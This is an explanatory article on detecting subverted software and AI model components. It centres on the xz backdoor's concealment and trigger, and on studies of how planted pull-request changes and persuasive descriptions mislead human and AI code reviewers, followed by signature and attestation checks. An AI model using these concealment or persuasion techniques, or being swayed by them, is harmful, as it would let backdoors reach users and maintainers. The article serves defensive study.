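# Detecting subverted trusted components in software and AI model supply chains

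## What a subverted component is, and the xz backdoor as an example

Nearly every program depends on software that other people wrote. A web server relies on one library for encryption, another for compression, and the compiler that turned both into machine code, and the person who operates the server has usually read none of this code. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) repeats an estimate that 90% of modern applications contain open-source components, meaning code that anyone may read, use and change. AI models are reused in much the same way. A company downloads a model that another organisation trained, adapts it to its own work and connects it to its documents or code. Both the server operator and the company may want to know whether anybody tampered with a component before it reached them.

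A trusted component is software or a model that others run with significant privileges and without rechecking it each time. It becomes a subverted component when somebody deliberately alters it to serve someone other than its users while it still does its normal job. Intent distinguishes subversion from an ordinary bug. A compression library that still compresses perfectly but also gives an attacker access could stay in place for years, whereas users would replace a broken one within a day.

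Often the alteration is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only in response to an input or circumstance its author chose, called the trigger. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes backdoors in source code as hidden functions that use a secret trigger to give extra privileges to people who know about them. Its simplest example is vsFTPd, a file-transfer server that attackers tampered with in 2011. Entering ":)" as the user name on a tampered copy opened a remote shell with full control of the machine. In a language model, the trigger might be a phrase in the prompt, a date or a topic.

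An insider here is anyone acting with legitimate authority over a component, including an outsider who has taken over such a person's account. This is wider in one respect than the usual meaning. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. An account thief has no authorisation, but a computer that checks only the password or signing key cannot distinguish the thief from the owner.

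### From source to installation, and from data to deployment

Software begins as source code, the text that programmers write. They keep it in a repository, usually with Git, which stores each change as a commit with an author and a date. Many projects run automatic tests on every commit. A build turns the source into a binary that a computer can run, following scripts that differ from project to project. For a release, a maintainer (someone with the right to accept changes and publish versions) packs the source into an archive, often called a tarball, and usually signs it cryptographically. Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora fetch that archive, build it on their own machines and offer the result as a package, which users' computers install, often automatically. Somebody can modify the code at each link, from source through build to packaging and distribution, according to SLSA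 (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a standard for protecting and recording these steps.

To make an AI model, developers collect text, images or other examples and run a training program over them. The program adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network does its task well. The result is a base model, which the same developers or somebody else may then fine-tune by training it further on a smaller collection of examples. Fine-tuning can change all the weights, or it can produce an adapter, a small file of added weights that the user loads alongside the base model. To deploy the model, somebody puts the weights on a server with the software that runs them, often with standing instructions and access to other tools. An attacker can insert poisoned data at the start of this chain or swap a file near its end. A programmer can read source code line by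 line and follow what it does, but nobody can do that with a file of weights, and repeating a large training run costs far more than repeating a software build.

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer of xz

The xz case involved almost every stage of the software supply chain, and several people have documented it in detail. XZ Utils is a set of tools for compressing files, and other programs use its library, liblzma. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) counts nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages that used XZ Utils. Lasse Collin designed the file format with others between 2005 and 2008 and then maintained the tools without pay.

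*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Russ Cox, 2024) reconstructs the social side of the attack. On 29 October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first patch to the project's mailing list, a harmless settings file for text editors. Other harmless patches followed, and Collin merged one in February 2022. In April someone called Jigar Kumar began to complain that Tan's patches were waiting too long. In May someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anybody still maintained the Java version. Collin replied on 8 June that long-term mental health issues, among other things, had limited what he could do, and reminded the list that this was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens later wrote that he was sorry about Collin's health and asked why he did not pass the project on. By 29 June Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

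Several of these correspondents used addresses that have never appeared elsewhere online, even in leaked data, and Cox thinks somebody probably invented these people to wear Collin down. By 30 December 2022 Tan was merging changes directly. A co-maintainer could add code without anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024). Cox dates Tan's first release to March 2023, while Przymus and Durieux date it to December 2022.

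Most of Tan's work was legitimate. Przymus and Durieux classified Tan's changes line by line and found more documentation and translation than program code. Tan also reviewed other people's patches competently, announced releases and answered bug reports. Eight of the commits Tan contributed over two years and five months contained malicious code.

Some of the ordinary-looking work prepared, or may have prepared, for the attack. In March 2023 Tan changed the settings of OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that looks for crashes by running programs on generated inputs, so that its bug reports went to Tan. In June a newcomer called Hans Jansen sent patches that used "ifunc", a feature that lets a library choose between versions of a function while a program is starting. The backdoor later depended on this feature. In July Tan disabled ifunc in the OSS-Fuzz builds, saying that it clashed with another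 testing tool. Cox acknowledges that this change may have been innocent, and Przymus and Durieux could not determine whether the ifunc patches were part of the plan or a genuine improvement.

### The payload and the build script

On 23 February 2024 Tan added new test files to xz. Two of them, one labelled as corrupt and the other as good, held the backdoor in scrambled form. A compression library needs odd and damaged files to test its decoder. According to xz's notes, written long before Tan arrived, people had made many of these files by hand, and there was no source more readable than the files themselves. A reviewer who opens such a file sees meaningless bytes. Freund (2024) pointed out in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, the report that made the attack public, that no test in version 5.6.0 used the two files.

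The files did nothing on their own. The instruction to unpack them came a day later in the release archive of version 5.6.0 and was never in the public repository. That difference alone would have alarmed nobody, because xz's archives normally include generated build scripts that the repository lacks. Tan put an altered copy of a standard file, build-to-host.m4, among these scripts. Cox compares it with the genuine file in *The xz attack shell script* (2024). The altered copy has a higher version number, a more recent copyright year and a handful of cryptic extra lines, and Cox calls these changes "a fairly plausible set of diffs". Collin confirms in Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024) that Tan made and signed the malicious archives.

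The extra lines ran in stages during the build. They first searched the source folder for a file containing a particular pattern of hash marks and letters, which only the "corrupt" test file did. They repaired that file by swapping a few characters, decompressed it and ran the text inside as a script. That script opened the "good" test file, kept some stretches of bytes and discarded others, undid a simple substitution cipher, decompressed what was left and ran the result as another script. This last script went ahead only on 64-bit Intel-type Linux machines with the usual compiler and linker, and only if the build was producing a Debian or Red Hat style package, so a programmer who built xz for private use got a clean library. It then edited the build instructions so that precompiled code from the "good" test file became part of liblzma. Freund thought the packaging condition was meant to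 make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

### The change to SSH login

SSH is the standard way to log in to a remote Linux machine, and sshd is the server program that decides who may log in. The OpenSSH project, which writes sshd, does not use the compression library liblzma. But Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify sshd so that it can report to systemd, the program that starts and supervises services, and the library they use for those reports loads liblzma into the sshd process.

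When sshd starts, the operating system's loader fills in a table with the address of every outside function the program will call, then locks the table. Code that uses ifunc runs before the lock. The backdoor used that interval to overwrite the entry for RSA_public_decrypt, which sshd calls when it checks a login made with an RSA key, so sshd ran the attacker's code instead.

Securelist's *XZ backdoor*, an analysis by the security company Kaspersky, describes the trigger. An RSA key contains a very large number, into which the attacker could pack a command. The backdoor acted only if the command had the right format, was signed with a private key that the attacker held, and matched the particular server. It could then accept any password, run any command with full privileges, and suppress log entries or rewrite a successful login as a failed one. Login worked as before for everyone else.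 A tester might find a short trigger such as ":)" by trial and error, but nobody can guess a valid signature, and a command recorded on one server would not have worked on another.

### How Andres Freund found it

The hidden code had bugs. From 4 March 2024, testers of Red Hat's distributions saw Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, report errors in liblzma. Tan published a supposed fix on 8 March as a distraction. The next day Tan made the actual repair by replacing the two test files, and said the originals had come from random data that nobody could regenerate. Version 5.6.1 came out the same day. Over these weeks Tan pressed a Fedora packager to adopt the new release, and Jansen reappeared to ask Debian to do the same.

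Andres Freund, who found the backdoor, works at Microsoft on the PostgreSQL database and had no part in xz or OpenSSH. Within hours of publishing his report, he explained how he found it in a comment on the Linux news site LWN (andresfreund, 2024, *A backdoor in xz*). He had been timing very small differences in database performance and wanted the machine idle, but sshd processes kept using the processor, even though the login attempts they were handling had wrong user names and failed at once. A profiler, which records where a program spends its time, pointed to liblzma but could not identify the function. Then he remembered an odd Valgrind warning from a few weeks before. His account corrects the usual story, repeated in *Half a Second* (Mastronardi, 2026), that he noticed a login taking half a second too long.

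Freund measured 0.299 seconds for a refused login with the clean library and 0.807 seconds with the altered one. He measured this half-second delay afterwards, and explained in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024) that it let him check quickly whether the backdoor was active. This was useful because the backdoor switched itself off when he started sshd by hand in the normal way, and under some debugging tools. For a time he blamed Debian, because building from the Git repository did not reproduce the fault. He alerted Debian and a private list of distributions on 28 March 2024 and published his findings the next day.

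By then, according to Datadog Security Labs' *The XZ Utils backdoor (CVE-2024-3094)* (2024), the altered versions had reached Debian's development branches, the Fedora 40 beta, Kali and Arch, but no release of Ubuntu or Amazon Linux. Arch does not modify sshd to load the library, so the backdoor had no path to login there. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor. Nobody has identified the person or group behind Jia Tan. Freund said the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences", and that the extra processor use might have gone unnoticed on a machine with a web browser open.

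### Three questions for a verifier

A careful distributor checking xz 5.6.0 in February 2024 would have needed to establish whether the source was free of malicious code, whether the artifact was built from that source, and whether the artifact did only what it should. An artifact is a file that a step of the supply chain produces, such as an archive, a binary or a set of weights.

The repository contained the payload, but reading the source would probably not have revealed it. The payload was stored in two binary files disguised as test files, in a folder where such files belonged. Tukaani describes them as harmless without the code that was never in the repository. A reviewer could reasonably have asked why no test used the files, but that alone would not have proved anything.

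Whether the artifact came from the source depends on which source the distributor means. Debian's build machines compiled what the release archive contained, so comparing Debian's package with the archive would have revealed nothing wrong. Comparing the archive with the Git repository would have revealed build-to-host.m4, along with a number of legitimate generated files, but somebody would still have had to compare that file with the standard copy. Arch changed its package to build from Git on the day Freund reported the backdoor. An attacker with Tan's rights could get around that change by committing the script to Git, though more people might read it there.

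The library compressed files correctly and sshd let authorised users in, so tests of those functions would have passed. The differences were in processor time, memory errors and one redirected function call, and recognising any of them as abnormal required knowing how sshd normally behaved.

The same questions apply to a model, but each is harder to answer. The data and training program correspond to the source code, and the weights correspond to the binary.

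We can judge any check by its detection rate, which is the share of subverted components it flags, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of clean components it flags. Kokkonis and colleagues report both for Lily, their tool for spotting backdoors in new versions of a program by running it on generated inputs. Lily flagged on average 90% of backdoored commits and 83% of backdoored releases, and raised false alarms on 0.2% of safe commits and 4.3% of safe releases. At that rate, a distribution that vetted 1,000 clean releases would have about 43 false alarms to investigate. If it also vetted one backdoored release, Lily would on average have an 83% chance of flagging it. These rates come from trials with 13 backdoors for commits and 50 for releases, and may not hold against an attacker who has studied the check beforehand.

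### The insider and the account thief

When the news broke, people could not at first tell which kind of attacker they were facing. Björn Persson noted on a Fedora mailing list that the same key had apparently signed the current archives on GitHub and the older ones on Collin's site. He reasoned that the attacker had either prepared for a long time or broken into an honest developer's machine and taken the key, the GitHub account and probably everything else. The signature would be valid in either case. Standards writers often treat the two kinds of attacker together for this reason. SLSA mentions insider threats and compromised accounts together, although its *Threats & mitigations* uses "insider threat" only for an authorised person who makes an unauthorised change.

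From the start, Freund thought an insider was more likely than a thief using a stolen account. The malicious activity ran for several weeks, and during that time the committer was discussing the supposed fixes on public mailing lists. A thief could have done this only if the account's owner didn't notice in all those weeks. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation reached the same view and listed the case in its catalogue of supply-chain attacks as *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*. Tan had come from outside the project, very probably under a false name, but Collin himself had granted Tan's authority.

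An attack on the programming language PHP in March 2021 is a useful contrast. According to Datadog Security Labs, intruders broke into the project's Git server and added a backdoor under the names of existing maintainers. The intruders only appeared to have a maintainer's authority. The real maintainers could disown the change, and the project caught it before any official release.

Tan had time and knew the checks well. Tan put the payload in the one folder where unreadable files were normal, and the script in the archive, which was expected to contain extra files. Tan could also change the checks, as with the OSS-Fuzz settings, and when Valgrind correctly warned of a problem, others expected Tan to explain it. Someone who steals a password has at most a few of these advantages, and only until the account's owner notices the intrusion.

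The clean-up also differs. The owner of a stolen account can identify which changes are not theirs, and changing the passwords and keys shuts the thief out. After the xz backdoor was discovered, everything Tan had contributed was suspect, and Collin had to review almost three years of commits to find the eight malicious ones.

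## Reviewing source code for a planted change

A verifier can check source code for malicious changes by reading what has changed since the last trusted version. In most open-source projects, a contributor proposes a change as a pull request, and another person or an AI system reviews it before a maintainer merges it. The reviewer sees a title, a description, the name of the submitting account, and a diff that lists the added and removed lines in each file.

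A hostile author controls nearly everything the reviewer sees in a change request. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) treats the diff, the title, the description and every comment, document and test in the request as untrusted, because a reviewer cannot infer the author's intent. A comment may state that another function has already checked the input, and a test may assume the same, so the reviewer has to look for that check in the code. Sometimes the flaw is not visible in the diff because it depends on unchanged code elsewhere. The reviewer also learns little from the account name when the suspect is an insider.

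*SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a small but harmful edit. A JavaScript program starts another program with execFileSync, which passes the arguments as a list. The edit replaces this with execSync, which runs everything as one command line in the system's shell, so anyone who can influence an argument can add a command of their own. The edit is described as "API normalization", and a programmer tidying up in a hurry could have made the same change.

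Melo and colleagues made all their malicious changes by reversing real security fixes. Each change therefore restores code that developers once wrote, presumably in good faith, and a reviewer cannot tell from the code alone whether the flaw was planted or a mistake. If a reviewer notices the flaw, the attacker can also apologise for it as a slip and try again later. A reviewer has to look for flaws of every kind and judge intent only when there is other evidence, such as a false description of the change or a second apparent mistake in the same place.

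### Where to start in a suspicious update

A new release may change thousands of lines, so a verifier who suspects a planted change must decide what to read first. It makes sense to list the changed files by type and start with those that control the build and release, because a few lines there can bring in any amount of hidden code. The order below is based on how past attacks worked, not on a trial comparing it with other orders.

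The verifier should review build scripts first, because they run on the build machine and choose what goes into the binary. The verifier should check what each changed line runs, reads or downloads, and be wary of any script that searches the source folder for a file and decodes it, as the xz script did. That script was only in the release archive, so the verifier has to compare the archive with the repository as well as read the commits. If a tool generated a file, running the tool again and comparing the two copies is easier than reading the file.

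Release workflows come next. These files set when a hosting service tests, builds and publishes the software, and which passwords and signing keys each step receives. Anyone who edits one may be able to publish unreviewed code or copy the keys. The settings of automated tests and scanners belong in the same group, because an attacker may want to turn off the checks that would detect the planted change.

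The verifier can then check binary files, such as images, compressed samples and precompiled libraries. A diff usually shows only that such a file has changed, so it helps to find out which part of the program or its tests uses the file, how it was made, and whether someone else could recreate it from something readable. If nobody can answer these questions, the file's contents remain unreviewed even if every reviewer has approved the change.

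New dependencies need attention because they bring in code that the diff does not show. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2018 attack on event-stream, a widely used JavaScript library. A commit whose message described a routine update added a dependency called flatmap-stream, which contained a backdoor for stealing the keys to Bitcoin wallets. Nobody noticed for months. In a survey of 182 practitioners reported in *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022), eight said without prompting that they cannot always check a library's code during review because it may not be in the project they maintain. A new dependency therefore needs its own review, beginning with its build scripts.

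The ordinary source code is worth reading only after that, starting with any check that the update deletes or loosens. These include checks on who may do something, what input the program accepts, and how long a login stays valid. A study of Chromium OS shows that human reviewers are poor at noticing flaws in these checks.

### How well people find flaws

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether reviewers miss security flaws because they are not looking for them. They recruited developers online and analysed the work of 150, of whom 71% had at least three years of professional experience. Everyone reviewed the same 160 lines of Java, which registered new users of a website and contained two flaws. If a database query failed, the program wrote the query to a log, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. It also hashed passwords with MD5, which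 has been unsafe for years.

The researchers gave 33 of the reviewers no special instructions. They asked another 41 to look for security problems and gave them a definition of a vulnerability. Another 35 received the same request and a checklist of 22 items, and the last 41 received a checklist of seven items that all applied to this code.

In the group without instructions, one reviewer of 33 (3%) found the password in the log and seven (21%) found MD5. Among the 117 who knew that security mattered, 46% found the password and 62% found MD5. The request raised the odds of detection, meaning the number of successes for each failure, about eightfold. Braz and colleagues report this as making detection eight times more likely, but the detection rate rose about fifteenfold for the password and threefold for MD5. Neither checklist produced a significant further improvement.

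The gain is large for one sentence of instruction, and the reviewers' comments help to explain it. Several in the first group said they had concentrated on structure and readability, and three thought finding such flaws was not their responsibility. Braz and Bacchelli's survey is consistent with this explanation. When asked what they look for in a review, nine of the 182 respondents named security. After the survey mentioned security, 111 said they always consider it.

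Even so, more than half of the prompted reviewers missed a password going into a log file. Both flaws were common and appeared in a short piece of code that nobody had tried to disguise. Two security engineers who tested the material beforehand found both. Somebody planting a flaw would choose one that is harder to find. Every participant saw flawed code, so the experiment gives no false alarm rate.

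In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied reviews in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. They used a case-control design, which starts with two groups that had different outcomes and looks back for what distinguished them. From 404,878 reviews, they identified 516 in which a reviewer had caught a security defect. They then traced later security fixes back to 374 changes that had introduced a defect and passed review. The comparison shows which defects got through more often, but 516 out of 890 is not a detection rate because the two groups came from separate searches.

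Reviewers did best when a few lines were enough to reveal the problem. They caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous and 95% of failures to release a resource properly. They missed 89% of input-checking defects, 88% of access control defects, and 95% of defects in which a program kept using a resource after it had been released or had expired. A reviewer has to run the code or understand much more of the program to notice these. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because Paul and colleagues found the successful reviews by searching the comments for security terms, including the names of some dangerous functions.

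Reviewers were more likely to miss a defect when the change touched more directories, and this was the strongest predictor. They caught more defects in longer reviews and when they had often reviewed the same file before. The odds of catching a defect were 4.55 times higher if the change was a bug fix. Reviewers who had done many reviews overall caught fewer defects, perhaps because they were tired or rushed. The number of reviewers made no significant difference, which matters for projects that rely on enforced two-person review.

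The study covered accidental defects in one project, and the associations it found may not be causal. But an attacker can choose most of these conditions, for example by planting a kind of flaw that reviewers are less likely to catch or by spreading it across several directories.

To study deliberate deception directly, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota sent the Linux kernel's maintainers patches that looked like small improvements but would have introduced vulnerabilities. They described these "hypocrite commits" in a 2021 paper. According to *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026), such patches partly got past the kernel's reviewers. Kernel developers objected that Wu and Lu had experimented on them without their knowledge or consent and had wasted their time. Wu and Lu withdrew their paper, which the IEEE Symposium on Security and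 Privacy had already accepted.

The episode shows that disguised flaws can get through a careful project's review, but it does not give a usable detection rate. Repeating it ethically would require the reviewers' consent, and Braz and colleagues' results suggest that telling reviewers what to expect would change how much they find.

### AI reviewers and attacks in several parts

Researchers can test AI reviewers on as many planted flaws as they like, and the results matter because projects already rely on these reviewers. By late 2025, AI systems took part in one in seven pull requests, according to the company PullFlow, as quoted by Alexopoulos and colleagues.

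An insider with time can divide an attack among several pull requests, each harmless by itself. In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) built 208 such attacks on ten real projects, mostly web software written in Python. They had an AI agent choose a risk specific to the project, then write the complete malicious change and an exploit (a program that shows the attack working). A second agent then divided the change into two to eight pieces, usually two or three.

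The researchers ran every attack before accepting it. The exploit had to succeed on the repository containing all the pieces and fail when any one piece was removed, which showed that each piece was necessary. It also had to fail at every stage before the last piece was added. The project's own tests had to pass on all of these versions, because otherwise the exploit might have failed only because the program was broken. Two people then judged whether each pull request looked plausible.

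Wang and colleagues presented each attack in four ways:

- whole, in a single pull request;
- divided, with one piece in each request;
- divided, with 16 genuine changes from the project's history placed between the pieces;
- divided, with each piece combined with a genuine change under a description that accounted for both.

The evaluation covered six systems, made by pairing each of three reviewing tools with two models. A system counted as detecting an attack if at least one of its reports named the actual harm and connected it to one of the malicious requests. The table gives the detection rates.

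| Model and tool | Whole | Divided | Genuine changes between | Combined with genuine changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 79% | 79% | 66% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 67% | 71% | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini in Copilot Code Review | 64% | 65% | 59% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Copilot Code Review | 61% | 62% | 56% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCodeReview | 56% | 60% | 55% | 46% |
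| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCodeReview | 42% | 47% | 34% | 29% |

Dividing an attack left detection unchanged or raised it by up to five points, probably because a system that reviews three requests has three chances to notice something. Placing genuine changes between the pieces lowered detection by 5 to 13 points, and combining each piece with genuine work lowered it by 10 to 18. The choice of model and tool affected detection about as much. The best system still missed a fifth of the attacks when it was given each one whole.

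The amount of material the system reviewed at once had the largest effect on detection. Wang and colleagues ran all three tools on Claude Haiku 4.5 and mixed up to 24 genuine changes in with the malicious ones. The tools detected 50% to 60% of the attacks when they reviewed each request separately, but only 16% to 22% when they received the whole series as one input. Without the genuine changes, the two methods' detection rates were within four percentage points of each other, so the added material caused the drop.

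This matters for a distributor, who typically receives a release containing months of work. In this trial, an AI reviewer given the entire difference between two versions, which is the convenient approach, missed about four attacks in five. Reviewing the release one change at a time takes longer but would probably find more.

Access to a project's history helped review tools detect attacks, but only a little. When Wang and colleagues hid the history, detection fell from 55% to 44% with OpenCodeReview, from 65% to 61% with Claude Code and from 56% to 52% with Copilot. Even with the history, the tools missed between 35% and 45% of the attacks.

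The planted change affected a "trust this browser" feature, which lets people skip part of a login on a familiar machine. One edit removed the password from the data that identified the browser, and another extended the time limit. Together they let a thief keep using a stolen cookie after its owner had changed the password, and beyond its expiry date. The reviewing tool found both edits and described them correctly, but it called them deliberate trade-offs between security and convenience and reported no problem. More history would not have helped, because the tool already had the relevant lines and misjudged their combined effect.

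Wang and colleagues do not report how often the tools flagged harmless changes, and a tool that flagged every change would have a high detection rate. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested for false alarms by giving six models 247 files with a known vulnerability and 250 files in which developers had repaired one. With a neutral prompt, five of the six models flagged at least 88% of the repaired files. The researchers examined 240 of these alarms by hand and found that 75% were false, while the rest pointed to some other genuine bug. Models that correctly flagged a file as vulnerable often named the wrong problem. The trial used single files and older models, the newest being Claude Opus 4.5, so its rates do not carry over to PRWeaver. They do show why a detection rate alone is little evidence that a tool is practical for everyday use.

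### How descriptions and names affect an AI reviewer

Melo and colleagues kept the code the same and varied only the description that came with it. They took 150 real vulnerabilities, reversed the fixes and presented each reversal as a pull request with 15 kinds of description. In some they called the change a tidy-up. In others they claimed that a colleague had already approved it, cited an outside authority or said it was urgent. From the 2,250 requests they kept 1,062 that had fooled at least one of two small models, and gave these to eight reviewing agents. The agents' instructions, like those for Braz and colleagues' first group, did not mention security.

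Descriptions were most likely to get a planted change accepted when the agent could not check their claims. The weaker agents rejected fewer than 35% of requests whose descriptions mentioned an earlier approval or said that other software required the change. They did better when the claim was about the diff itself. GPT-5.4-nano, for example, often noticed when a description promised new tests that the diff did not contain. GLM-5 was one of the stronger agents, but most of its errors under the "already approved" description depended on the wording. When the same code changes came with a different description, it rejected more than 80% of them.

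Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were the hardest to mislead, and in about a quarter of its reviews Opus 4.7 noted that someone seemed to be trying to deceive it. The figures for the weaker agents need some caution. Two of the eight agents were the small models used to filter the cases, so the test included only cases that at least one of them had already got wrong. Every request was also malicious, so an agent that rejected everything would have had a perfect score.

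Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, avoided this last problem by also testing harmless code. They gave eight models 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and the 435 repaired versions, and varied three things around the code: who had written it, how the request described the task, and what an earlier scan had supposedly concluded. Switching from a reassuring to an alarming task description changed the share of vulnerable functions that a model flagged by an average of 33% of its normal rate. The average change was 24% for the earlier scan and 18% for the author.

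These cues did not make the models better at telling vulnerable functions from repaired ones. LLaMA 3.3 flagged 46 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions and 45 points more of the repaired ones when it was told that a newcomer with a poor record had written them. Across all the models and conditions, detections and false alarms rose and fell together almost exactly. A verifier who tells a model to be suspicious of a particular author will therefore get more correct detections but also more false alarms. Whatever the cue, only about half of the flagged functions were vulnerable, about the same proportion as in the whole test set.

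Information about the author affected the commercial models much less than the open ones, and GPT-5.2 became slightly more critical when told that a security expert had written the code. When Alexopoulos and colleagues added stock claims of expertise to harmful changes, deployed reviewers treated some of these claims as grounds for suspicion. The claims helped in only one of 264 cases, and they did not help when the researchers repeated that review.

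### Withholding the description or asking for a security argument

If descriptions mislead reviewers, a project could hide the descriptions. Alexopoulos and colleagues tried this with two widely used review systems, Claude Code and CodeRabbit, on 33 changes that put back known vulnerabilities. With a bare one-line description, the systems rejected 29 of the changes. When the researchers could rewrite the description and resubmit after each rejection, the systems eventually approved 32.

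Removing the pull request's description restored detection in 16 of those 32 cases. Also removing the commit message and code comments restored it in 12 of the other 16. The systems had also missed the remaining four with the bare description, so persuasion did not cause those misses.

Withholding the description therefore made the reviewer as good as it had been without the persuasion. It had done well without persuasion partly because the changes reversed published fixes, which the systems could look up in the project's history. PRWeaver's attacks were new, and the tools missed between 21% and 58% of them even in a single request. Hiding the description would also not have helped with a flaw that the reviewer saw and judged acceptable, like the two edits to the trusted browser.

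Telling a model to ignore the text around the code is easier than removing that text, but less reliable. Shahriar and colleagues took vulnerable functions that each model had already flagged and added several kinds of reassuring signals to the surrounding text. They then added a warning that this text might come from the person who had submitted the code. With the warning, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly cleared 6% of the functions instead of 45%, and GPT-5.2 cleared 9% instead of 33%. The five open models still cleared between 39% and 88%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly cleared more functions with the warning (25%) than without it (16%).

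*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a study called ALIBI, which found that separating code from unverifiable comments worked better than instructing the model to distrust them. It also cites a contrary result from Thornton, who found in a test of 100 samples that hostile comments had no significant effect on frontier models. Both results could hold if the strongest models resist simple hostile comments and weaker ones do not, but a project that does not know how its reviewer behaves would be safer removing the comments.

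A reviewer who never sees a patch's description may be unable to tell a mistake from an intended change, because the reason for the change is missing. The Linux kernel, as Zhang and colleagues note, requires contributors to explain what a patch does and why. Reviewers can get most of the benefit of hiding the description by judging the diff first and reading the description afterwards. Melo and colleagues recommend treating the description as a list of claims and testing each against the code, the tests, the history or some independent source.

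A project might also require contributors to explain why each change is safe. Honest contributors may find their own mistakes while writing the explanation, but the requirement is a poor defence against dishonest ones, because a capable AI system can produce a convincing argument for almost any change. The systems that Alexopoulos and colleagues tested accepted several false arguments. One was presented as a mathematical proof that users could never see data they were not entitled to. The proof assumed that the program enforced this restriction, but the change removed the code that enforced it. The reviewing system gave the change ten out of ten for security. Such an argument helps only if the reviewer identifies its assumptions and finds the code that makes them true.

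Software can do part of this comparison. Zhang and colleagues altered genuine commit messages so that they no longer matched their diffs, and asked six open models to tell the altered messages from the originals. On average the models caught 86% of the false messages, but they also flagged 36% of the true ones, which would mean about 360 false alarms in a project with 1,000 honest commits. The models were good at noticing a wrong file name or a message that described the wrong operation. They were worse when the message misstated the purpose of a change, and an attacker can describe everything else about a planted change truthfully. Honest contributors could make the alarms more informative by checking their messages before submitting, which *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (2026) recommends particularly where an AI agent wrote the description.

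## Checking signatures and build records

Reviewers read source code, but most people install a file that somebody else built from it, and in the xz attack the two did not match. A verifier must also check that the file came from the reviewed source through the project's usual build process. Software can do much of this checking on every download if someone has recorded which source and build process to expect.

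### The records behind one package

Axios is a library that JavaScript programs use to send requests over the web. Developers download it about 100 million times a week from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. A developer who wants version 1.14.0 can use several records to check that the download is genuine.

A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. Changing one byte gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash if the hash function is a modern one. When the developer first installs axios, npm's program records the package's hash in a lockfile, which lists the exact package versions that a project uses. On later installs, it calculates the hash again and stops if the two differ. Holding a component to a recorded hash is called pinning. A match shows that the file hasn't changed, but the original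 file may already have been malicious. The recorded hash also can't be used to check a new version, because each version has a different hash.

A signer computes a digital signature from a file and a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The npm registry signs packages with its own key. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, notes that a registry's signature protects against a tampered copy on another server. It does not protect against a stolen access token (a password for programs), because the registry signs a release uploaded with a stolen token the same way it signs a genuine release.

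A build attestation is more informative. For an npm package, it gives the source repository, the commit and the workflow that produced the file. Many projects run their workflows on GitHub Actions, which issues each run a short-lived identity token. Sigstore, a public signing service, accepts this token and issues a certificate in the workflow's name, so the project needs no permanent signing key. With trusted publishing, the workflow can also use such a token to upload the package, so the maintainer need not keep a long-lived access token that someone could steal.

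Sigstore enters each signature in a transparency log, a public list from which nobody can remove or change an entry without detection. The log records when the signing happened, and maintainers can search it for signatures they did not make, but it does not stop anyone from signing a malicious file.

### Verifying a release

A verifier can check these records in the following order.

1. Pin the hash of a version that somebody has examined, and refuse any file that does not match.
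2. Verify the signature and check whose key or identity made it. A pass shows that the file has not changed since that party signed it.
3. Verify the attestation and confirm that the hash in it belongs to the downloaded file.
4. Compare the repository, commit, workflow and builder (the platform that ran the build) with the expected ones.

The last step matters because anyone can get a valid attestation for a package built in their own repository. In 2026 Bloom Security found that npm's trusted publishing identified repositories only by name. If a maintainer renamed or deleted a repository, a stranger could register the old name and publish new versions of the package. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* describes how Bloom carried out the whole attack on its own package. The release had a valid attestation that listed the attacker's repository.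 A user who only checked that the attestation was valid would have accepted it, but one who knew the project's current repository would have noticed the difference. GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix in October.

The verifier should take the expected values from earlier releases and the project's documentation and write them down before a suspicious release arrives. The expected commit should be the one that reviewers read, since otherwise the build record may describe code they did not review.

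### SLSA's levels

SLSA grades these protections in two tracks. The Build track covers the step from source to artifact. The Source track, added in version 1.2, covers how changes get into the source. The table summarises the levels that SLSA's *Build* and *Source* define.

| Level | Requirement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | The build platform records who built the package, how, and from what | Catching mistakes, such as a build from the wrong commit |
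| Build 2 | A hosted platform runs the build and signs the record itself | Preventing tampering after the build |
| Build 3 | The platform also stops builds from influencing one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build steps | Preventing tampering during the build |
| Source 1 | The project keeps its code under version control | Identifying each version exactly |
| Source 2 | The hosting platform preserves the history and records who made each change, when, and under which controls | Giving users a reliable history |
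| Source 3 | The platform continuously enforces the project's own rules on protected branches | Showing users which rules applied |
| Source 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change on those branches | Making it harder for one insider to plant a change |

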